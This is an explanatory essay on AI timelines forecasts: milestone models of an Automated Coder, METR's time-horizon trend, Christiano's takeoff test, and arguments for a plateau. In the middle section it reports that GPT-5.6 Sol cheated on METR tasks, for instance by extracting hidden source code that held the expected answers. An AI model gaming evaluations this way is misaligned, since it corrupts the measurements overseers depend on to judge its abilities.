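*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that press reports misstated the size of the change by comparing the old forecast's most likely year with the new model's median. The median can be much later than the most likely year, because these distributions have a long tail of late dates. In the original gaps method, Lifland's most likely year was 2027 but his median was December 2028.

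### Three ways to locate an Automated Coder

The December model still required someone to specify an AC's time horizon, and it was unclear whether any finite horizon was right. In August, Lifland and his AI Futures Project colleagues Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They call the three measures anchors because each one sets the effective compute at which the AC arrives. The rest of the model stays the same.

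The revenue anchor relates the leading AI developer's revenue to its best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which is roughly a year's progress. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow and assumed it would be five- to sevenfold a year. They guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an AC. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, neither of which has much to do with replacing programmers.

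For the uplift anchor, the model calculates the AC's arrival date from current coding uplift and its growth. The three forecasters were each to choose their own weights for the anchors, and uplift got the most weight. They had a clearer idea of how much uplift an AC would provide than of its time horizon or its developer's revenue, and they expected uplift to stay closer to an exponential trend.

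### A worked uplift forecast

Lifland and colleagues also give a version of the uplift forecast that needs only three numbers. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The subtraction is there because an uplift of 1x means no help, so an uplift of 2x is one unit of extra speed and 3x is two. If U is today's coding uplift, A is the uplift at which an AC arrives, and d is the doubling time in months, then

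months to an AC = d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for an AC. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings. At five months each they take 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives the other rows of this table:

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Doublings | Months | AC arrives |
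|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The choice of finishing line now matters much less than in the original time-horizon method, where Lifland's and Jurkovic's finishing lines were more than six doublings apart. Using the full model's 32x instead of 20x adds less than four months.

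The starting point matters more. The 4x figure comes from an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026. A METR study gave a range of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought this range was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Using these two sources alone gives dates for the AC from 2027 to 2030.

The doubling time also relies on surveys at Anthropic. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the extra speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which would mean doubling about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was well ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly to defer to colleagues who thought the pace was slower.

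The two survey figures are not quite comparable, because the earlier one is a median for 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always report three times the true extra speed, the estimated doubling time is still right, but AI is 1.6 doublings further from an AC than it seems, or eight months at Kokotajlo's pace. If the overestimate has been growing, the estimated doubling time is wrong too.

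A high uplift is also not enough to pass the staffing test. If AI does its share of the coding almost instantly, a twentyfold speed-up still leaves people doing 5% of the work. The three-number forecast assumes that AI will master the rest at about the same time. The full model makes the same assumption less obviously, because its automation curve approaches a ceiling above 100% (105% by default) and so must cross 100% if effective compute keeps growing. Lifland and colleagues think it unrealistic that AI would never be able to do some important coding tasks. Their view is plausible, but current uplift data cannot show how long the last few per cent will take.

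### How independent are the anchors?

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him almost the same date for an AC, and became slightly more confident as a result. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be, because the three have a lot in common.

All three dates come from the same simulation, with the same projections for chips and staff and the same account of how AI speeds up research. If chip production falls short of the projection, all three dates are too early. The measurements also overlap. Time horizon, uplift and revenue all describe the same few AI systems, so an unusually strong model raises all three, and much of the revenue comes from customers paying for help with coding.

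The same people also chose the parameters for each anchor. Kokotajlo says he guessed the values without working out the dates they implied. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. They also acknowledge that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift forecast before he set his own uplift parameters. Someone who already expects an AC in 2028 may find a revenue figure more plausible because it is consistent with that date.

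Because the anchors agree, the date no longer depends entirely on what a time horizon of many years would mean, which was the weakest part of the December model. But the forecasters agree less closely than the anchors do. After adjusting for factors outside the model, Kokotajlo's median for an AC was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three medians assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The three forecasters shared a model and had seen the same evidence, so the gap of more than two years between their medians is a better guide to the uncertainty than the agreement between anchors.

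### METR's simpler model

Another way to test a complicated model is to remove most of it and see whether the answer changes. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original time-horizon study, did this in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). His version has 8 parameters instead of 33, and he built it in about 15 hours. It doesn't use time horizons or treat research taste as a separate skill.

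Let L be the number of human researchers, C computing power, S software efficiency and f the share of AI research that AI can do. The model is

rate of increase of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. When AI does half the tasks, there are twice as many people for each remaining task, and when it does 99% there are a hundred times as many. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra chips help. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the research, and v determines how quickly further gains turn into automation.

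A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research in January 2026. At a third, AI does one task for every two it cannot do. At 99%, it does 99 for every one it cannot, so the ratio rises 198-fold, from 0.5 to 99. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of 198 raised to the power 1/v, which Kwa puts between 1.5 and 4.2. If 1/v is 3, that factor is nearly 8 million. Kwa assumed that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that pace, AI research reaches 99% automation in 6.2 years, in early 2032. If 1/v is 1.5, the date is early 2029, and if it is 4.2, the date is the second half of 2034.

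In the simulation itself, growth varies because automation speeds research up, while harder problems and, after 2029, slower growth in chips and staff hold it back. The median date is still 2032. In most runs, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its present level by 2035.

Kwa assumed that AI never automates quite all of the research, that capability growth has no built-in acceleration, and that no amount of work on automated tasks can make up for a shortage of work on the others. These assumptions should delay the date. He also let chips replace labour more easily than in the larger model, which should bring the date forward. He found that dates after 2036 required both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to research, unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it.

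Kwa also identified the AI Futures Model's most sensitive setting, how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets. Changing it alone can move the AC from 2028 to 2049. Going from 15 minutes to 125 years of working time takes about 20 doublings. If every doubling needs as much progress as the first, the total is 20 times the first. If each needs 10% less than the one before, the total is only 8.8 times the first. When more progress is needed, slower growth in chips after 2030 delays the AC even further. Kokotajlo had found a smaller effect with his own settings, where a plain exponential delayed the AC by five years, to 2034.

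Kwa's result supports the AI Futures Model in one respect, by showing that a forecast of very extensive automation in the early 2030s does not require superexponential time horizons or a separate theory of research taste. The support is not fully independent, because Kwa took his basic structure from that model and describes his parameter values as educated guesses based on other forecasts and on asking around. He also could not test his model on earlier years, because AI did too little of the research before 2025.

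In his model, the date depends most on v and on β, the rate at which software improvements get harder to find. Researchers can at least measure v. METR suggests repeating uplift studies over time, or giving older AI systems the work that people now give to newer ones and seeing how much less the older systems can do.

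## The case for steady exponential growth

Kwa's model has eight parameters, which is few for a milestone model, but an exponential forecast needs only a starting level and a doubling time. Researchers can measure both. People who prefer exponential forecasts distrust accounts of stages that nobody has seen yet, because every stage adds more guesses. They would rather extend a trend that has held for years while researchers changed the tasks, the software and the statistics behind it.

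They also expect AI to pass through every level of capability, so an AI that can do week-long tasks should come before one that can do month-long tasks. The wait between them should be about as long as the wait between earlier AIs whose horizons differed by the same factor.

### METR's measurements

Most of the evidence comes from METR, which focused on task length because it had observed that AI agents had more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the 50% time horizon of leading AI systems had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240).

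In January 2026, METR measured 14 of these systems again with its larger set of tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as METR's most recent estimate with the old tasks. But the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. For systems released since 2024, it was 89 days. The recent trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old systems and raised those for recent ones. The original GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by about a third, while GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes.

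| AI | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

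From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled nearly 15 times in just over seven years, or about once every six months.

Recent growth has exceeded the forecasts even of people who took the trend seriously. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says her median forecast in January 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run growth rate implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case growth had sped up. A few weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. She did not take that estimate literally, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. The interval around it runs from no improvement over Claude Opus 4.5 to a twelvefold improvement.

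The measurements then got even harder. In June, METR (2026) could not get a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such runs as failures gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, so the scoring rule alone can change the result by about 20 months of progress at the rate since 2023.

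In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially in METR's new results.

### How well the trend survives a change of method

Kwa and colleagues checked whether the growth depended on the success threshold and tasks they chose. The doubling time is almost the same for 80% horizons, at 204 days. They also scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones.

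Growth was also exponential on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in public software projects, but the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period. Part of the gap probably comes from the estimates of how long the tasks take people. Annotators estimated these times for engineers who already knew the software a little, and seem to have underestimated the easiest tasks most. This would make early systems look weaker than they were and the growth look faster.

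Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's statistical model and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading systems crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and 2025, which may have inflated the growth rate for those years. This cannot explain all of the faster growth, because o3 was already well past 30 minutes and the horizon still doubled three times in the year between o3 and Mythos Preview.

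Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's, so the trend does not seem to be caused by measuring ability in hours.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias, that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

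The exponential shape has held up better than any particular doubling time. These checks are less independent than they look, since most reuse METR's tasks and many of the same AI systems. The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting year. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Anyone who forecasts steady exponential growth has to explain why the doubling time should stop shrinking now.

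Greenblatt's main observation favours smooth growth, though. He had thought companies might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 if they greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from trial and error. They did expand it, and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but he saw no very large jump.

### Extending the trend from 16 hours

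If d is the doubling time, the wait from spring 2026 until AI reaches a horizon of H hours is

months = d × log₂(H / 16)

A working month is 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings away from 16. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 7 doublings.

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months (rate since 2024) | 10 months, early 2027 | 20 months, end of 2027 |
| 4.3 months (rate since 2023) | 15 months, summer 2027 | 30 months, autumn 2028 |
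| 7 months (rate since 2019) | 24 months, spring 2028 | 49 months, spring 2030 |

The starting point is uncertain too. The dates in the middle row come about eight months earlier if Mythos Preview's horizon was really 55 hours, and about four months later if it was 8.5 hours.

Kwa and colleagues made the same kind of calculation in 2025. With the horizon doubling every seven months, their central estimate for reaching one working month was mid-2029. That rate implies a horizon of about four hours in spring 2026, and Mythos Preview was at least two doublings ahead of that. The faster growth of 2024 and 2025 gave a date around 2027, but they had little confidence in it because it was based on only seven systems. So far the faster rate has been more accurate. The choice of rate affected the date much more than the statistical error in either rate did.

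### What a month-long or year-long horizon would mean

An AI with a 50% horizon of one working month would complete about half of the software tasks that take a newcomer a month, if the instructions are clear and a program can check the result. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that such an AI would transform society, even at 50% reliability.

Employees know their projects, so they can do more in a month than outside contractors can. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio holds for longer work, a maintainer could do a contractor's month of work in about 9 to 33 hours.

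An AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time should arrive later than one that completes them 50% of the time. Time horizons at 80% reliability have been four to six times shorter than at 50%, a gap of 2 to 2.6 doublings. At the growth rate since 2023, closing that gap would take 9 to 11 months, which moves the date from summer 2027 to spring 2028.

AI may lag much further behind on real research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those gaps equal a little over five doublings, or almost two years of growth at the rate since 2023.

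A constant gap would delay the exponential trend without slowing it. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the horizon on OpenAI's internal work rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated horizon did. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a slower trend, but they are a reason not to treat METR's dates as dates for real work.

AI is even further behind on work that depends on judgement. For its November update, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train an AI intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but they have no such check for the choice of a research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

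A horizon of a working year might be impossible to confirm with METR's current method. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. Four attempts at one year-long task would take 8,000 hours, more than three times the 2,529 hours of human work behind the entire original study. Even in the January 2026 set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian add that longer tasks may not get harder for AI at the same rate as current ones. There could be another easy stretch between a month and a year, or an unusually hard one.

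### Christiano's argument for continuous takeoff

METR's trend is an observation, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a theoretical reason to expect smooth progress in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the world, and would bring almost as much economic growth and military power. The world should therefore change dramatically before the most powerful systems exist.

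The argument relies on competition. If a simple change could make an AI product ten times better, some company would probably have made it already, so large improvements are unlikely to go unused until one developer finds them all at once.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts Christiano's debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a much more sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky objected that evolution had produced a sudden leap. Chimpanzees have brains built much like human ones, but they don't have a tenth of humanity's technology. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they should pick up such gains as they go. His reply weakens the analogy, though it depends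 on companies knowing which abilities to look for.

Smooth growth in ability can also have abrupt effects on the people living through it. In the essay's hypothetical example, an AI's IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about the AI in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and the AI transforms society in the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200, although the growth rate is the same in both years.

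### The growth test

Christiano predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. He called this a "slow" takeoff, although it would be far faster than any growth on record, and he gave a fast takeoff a probability of about a third.

History mostly fits the pattern. AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological change, looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are rough, but the earlier period includes the spread of farming, so one of the largest economic changes in history may have failed Christiano's test.

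The test measures the effects of AI on the economy, and these can be sudden even when AI improves steadily. *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose that everything else grows by 3% a year and the AI part grows g-fold. Total output begins its first one-year doubling when

AI part / everything else = 0.97 / (g − 2)

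If the AI part triples every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI is about half of the economy. Output has more than doubled over the previous four years, so takeoff counts as slow. If the AI part grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI is 11% of the economy. Output has grown by only 26% over the previous four years, so takeoff counts as fast. The AI part grows smoothly and exponentially in both cases, and the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is growth of about 3.2-fold a year. Regulation could also make takeoff count as fast by keeping capable AI out of much of the economy, as Yudkowsky argued.

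The test is also hard to reconcile with short timelines. If the first one-year doubling began at the end of 2028, output would have to double between the end of 2024 and the end of 2028 for takeoff to count as slow. After two years of growth at about 3%, it would need to grow by about 37% in each of the next two. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy before 2030 should probably expect Christiano's prediction to fail, even if AI's abilities improve without sudden jumps.

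Christiano's position also differs from a forecast of steady exponential growth in AI. World output now takes about 25 years to double, and he expects the doubling time to fall to four years and then to one, which would be superexponential growth. His argument supports the claim that AI will not skip levels, but not the claim that the time between levels will stay the same.

### Why a trend might stop

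A constant doubling time lasts only as long as the growth in chips, staff and better methods that produces it. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every 18 months to two years. Human engineers set that pace. If minds a million times as fast took over their work, it would be strange to expect the next doubling to take another 18 months.

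Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Growth should then speed up gradually, and forecasters would see doubling times shrink before collapsing. This is a good reply to the fear of a sudden break, but Christiano concedes that the doubling time will change.

People who extend the trend can reply that its causes have changed before without ending it. Horizons kept growing exponentially after reasoning models appeared, but they grew faster, so the change did affect the rate. A separate trend, for tasks that an AI must do without writing out its reasoning, failed more clearly. A forecast from data up to April 2026 had put the horizon for these tasks at about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in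 September 2026.

Kwa and colleagues expected AI-automated research to speed up their trend and slower growth in computing power to hold it back. The two effects could roughly cancel out, but they might not. At 4.3 months per doubling, going from tasks of one working month to tasks of one working year takes 15 months. It would take 8 months if automated research doubled the pace, and 31 if a shortage of chips halved it. Such changes would affect an extrapolation to month-long tasks less, because at the rate since 2023, more than half of the wait that began in spring 2026 had passed by December.

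## The case for a plateau

People who expect AI progress to level off can mean four things. AI's abilities may approach a ceiling. Developers may run short of chips, money or data. Abilities may keep growing while the economy takes decades to absorb them. Governments and companies may slow development on purpose. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the other three, so each needs its own evidence.

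### Four claims with one name

Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania make the most detailed case for a ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support a levelling-off about as well as they support exponential growth. They call a plateau plausible but do not claim it is certain.

An online post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, makes the claim about inputs. It links the recent surge in time horizons to the expansion of reinforcement learning, and predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing power. The larger that share, the more total computation a further expansion requires. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training computation, the company can expand it tenfold by raising the total by 9%. If it already uses half,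 a tenfold expansion requires 5.5 times the total. Milestone forecasters partly share this view, since the AI Futures Model also assumes that growth in chips and staff will slow.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, are the best-known proponents of the claim that economic effects will lag behind ability.

A deliberate slowdown is usually something people want but may not expect. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, organised an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that safety fears have dominated public debate about AI at least once a year since then. They did so again in September 2026, when President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. No general pause followed the 2023 letter. GPT-4, released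 the same month as the letter, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the best systems of late 2026 can do tasks several hundred times as long.

| Claim | What levels off | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability nears a ceiling | Capability, whatever developers spend | Each doubling of effective compute brings a smaller gain |
| Inputs run short | Chips, money or data, and then capability | Effective compute grows more slowly, but each doubling helps as much as before |
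| Effects lag | Change in jobs and output | Capability rises quickly while productivity barely moves |
| Society slows AI down | Training or use of AI | Laws, treaties or company pauses that hold |

### The S-curves in the ICML paper

Ge and colleagues used METR's horizons for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

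Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The parameter δ₁ sets how steeply the curve rises, and δ₂ sets when it rises. A numerical search found the values of γ, δ₁ and δ₂ that brought the curve closest to METR's figures.

Such a curve has an inflection point, where growth, in hours per month, stops rising and starts to fall. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to their own data in 2025 and found an inflection far in the future, which they took as evidence against an early plateau. Ge and colleagues found an inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before they released their paper.

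An inflection in June 2025 implies a low ceiling, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. GPT-5, released two months later, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. If the curve passes close to that point, its ceiling cannot be much above 4.6 hours. Percentage growth would also have fallen to half its initial rate by the inflection, so the doubling time should have been getting longer for some time.

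The paper's other model treats AI's ability as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

The base ability b comes mainly from the size of the model and its training data. The reasoning ability r comes from later training that teaches the model to work through problems, and counts as zero for systems without it. Each ability follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes that model much more useful.

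In their account, base ability grew exponentially until further scaling became too expensive. Reasoning then drove further growth, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, so two separate S-curves looked like one exponential. They estimate that base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and projected that reasoning would do so on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

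The paper includes a proof about a simplified version, in which several technologies have identical S-curves that bend one after another at regular intervals. With two technologies, the product of the curves grows roughly as e^(2x) while both are growing and as e^x after one has bent. Once both have bent, it stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum. More generally, growth slows each time a technology matures and stops after the last one, unless somebody invents another. Whether AI plateaus therefore depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming, a question Ge and colleagues leave to others.

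They compared five models by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the predicted and measured horizons:

| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 |
| Base × reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The single S-curve fits much better, but the comparison favours it. Its three values were chosen to minimise this error, while METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. On an ordinary scale, an error of five minutes counts as much for GPT-4, with a horizon of a few minutes, as for GPT-5, with one of more than two hours. The systems of 2024 and 2025 therefore largely determine the fit, and the five earlier years of exponential growth have little effect on it.

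Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also say that they tested every curve on the same few points they had used to fit it, that their two-part model has more adjustable parameters than METR's, and that nobody has validated the assumption that the two abilities multiply. They accept that exponential growth may well continue. Nevertheless, they changed the title from a question to a claim, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, in the version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. That version also calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts, and researchers can now use the paper's own curves to help develop them.

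### How the curves did against later models

On METR's newer tasks GPT-5's horizon is about 3.6 hours, so the single S-curve's ceiling should rise in proportion, to about 7 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours was still below the 7-hour ceiling. METR had published that measurement in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the model is not among the paper's 15 systems. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, with an interval that includes 7. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, lies entirely above the ceiling. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

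Correcting errors in METR's human completion times is unlikely to make the curve fit. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would shift GPT-5, its successors and the ceiling together.

The two-part model took longer to test because its second bend was not due until June 2026. By then its reasoning term should have been at half its maximum and its base term above half, so the horizon could grow by a factor of four at most, even if both terms reached their maximums. The model was tracking METR's seven-month exponential, which had reached roughly 5 hours by that date. Its ceiling is therefore below about 20 hours on the old tasks, or about 30 on the new ones. A working week is 40 hours, so this model has probably failed as well, though the margin is small for a quantity that METR finds so hard to measure.

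The seven-month exponential also did badly. Its forecast was at least two doublings too low by the spring of 2026, and until July the two-part model's forecast was almost the same. The later measurements are evidence against an early plateau and against the slower of METR's trends, but they don't rule out a plateau that starts in 2027 or 2030.

### Knowing that a curve must bend

The attempts so far support METR's warning that the early part of a logistic curve cannot determine its ceiling. Kwa and colleagues placed the inflection in the distant future, while Ge and colleagues placed it in June 2025 using a single curve. When Ge and colleagues fitted a two-part model to the same 15 systems, the final inflection came a year later.

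In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published a broader reply, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve). He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects that people keep expecting growth to start slowing just when they happen to be looking. Official forecasters predicted year after year that solar installations would level off, and the installations kept growing. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling out in countries where they kept falling. Alexander ranks the paper by Ge and colleagues first among such mistakes, because the next model released after their analysis landed far above their curve.

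He thinks a bend in a growth curve can sometimes be predicted. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads, and how many people can still catch it, can estimate when cases will peak. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines and stopped at about 3,500 km/h. A good engineer could have worked out the limit of the last engine type, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next one. Forecasters know some comparable facts about AI, such as the cost of data centres, but not how long researchers will keep finding new methods or why training on a larger scale works as well as it does.

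For a process that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the trend is T years old, one version of the rule gives the chance that it ends within the next t years as

P = t / (T + t)

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The rule then gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that the era ends within two years and a 50% chance that it lasts at least seven more. He argues that anyone who expects an earlier end should either offer an explicit model of AI progress or explain why the rule does not apply.

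The rule is less neutral than it looks, because the answer depends on when the trend began. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, 20 months before his essay. Counted from then, the rule gives about a 55% chance of another change within two years, though that change could be another acceleration, as the last one was.

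### The same doubt about exponentials

The strongest reply from the plateau side is that this uncertainty also weakens confident exponential forecasts. Ge and colleagues themselves say that data alone cannot rule out either kind of growth. Anyone who extends METR's trend line to year-long tasks assumes that growth won't slow before then.

Alexander's own rule shows how much doubt it would add. At METR's growth rate since 2023, AI reaches month-long tasks 15 months after spring 2026 and year-long tasks after 30. The chances that the trend changes before then are:

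| Trend dated from | Before month-long tasks | Before year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 43% | 60% |

These are rough numbers from a crude rule, but they affect the two forecasts differently. Extrapolating to month-long tasks requires the trend to last about another year, which is reasonable to expect of a trend several years old. Extrapolating to year-long tasks needs more support, such as a projection of chip supply or a model of how AI will speed up research. Predicting a date for the plateau needs the same kind of support, and so far the paper's dates have been less accurate than the simple extrapolation they were meant to challenge.

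Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that "improving exponentially" and "hitting the wall" both require a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. No measure of AI capability has this property. A plateau measured in hours might be steady progress on another scale. It might also appear because a test has run out of hard questions. METR (2026) acknowledged this risk in January, when it noted how few of its tasks were still beyond the newest models. Forecasts of particular events, such as a company managing without its programmers, are easier to test than forecasts of a curve's shape.

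### Slow effects without stalled ability

The main claim of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is about what happens after AI progress, though many people cite them as sceptics about the progress itself. They call AI "normal" to reject the picture of it as something like a separate species that will act on society from outside. The word does not mean that AI will matter little, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

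Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish advances in AI methods from the products built with them, and both from the adoption of those products. A new method can spread among researchers in weeks. A product takes longer to build and test, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades as well.

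A disappointing or impressive model is weak evidence for or against the thesis that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned readers who had been won over by the disappointing reception of GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood the thesis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) expect capabilities "to continue improving quickly", but argue that the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change.

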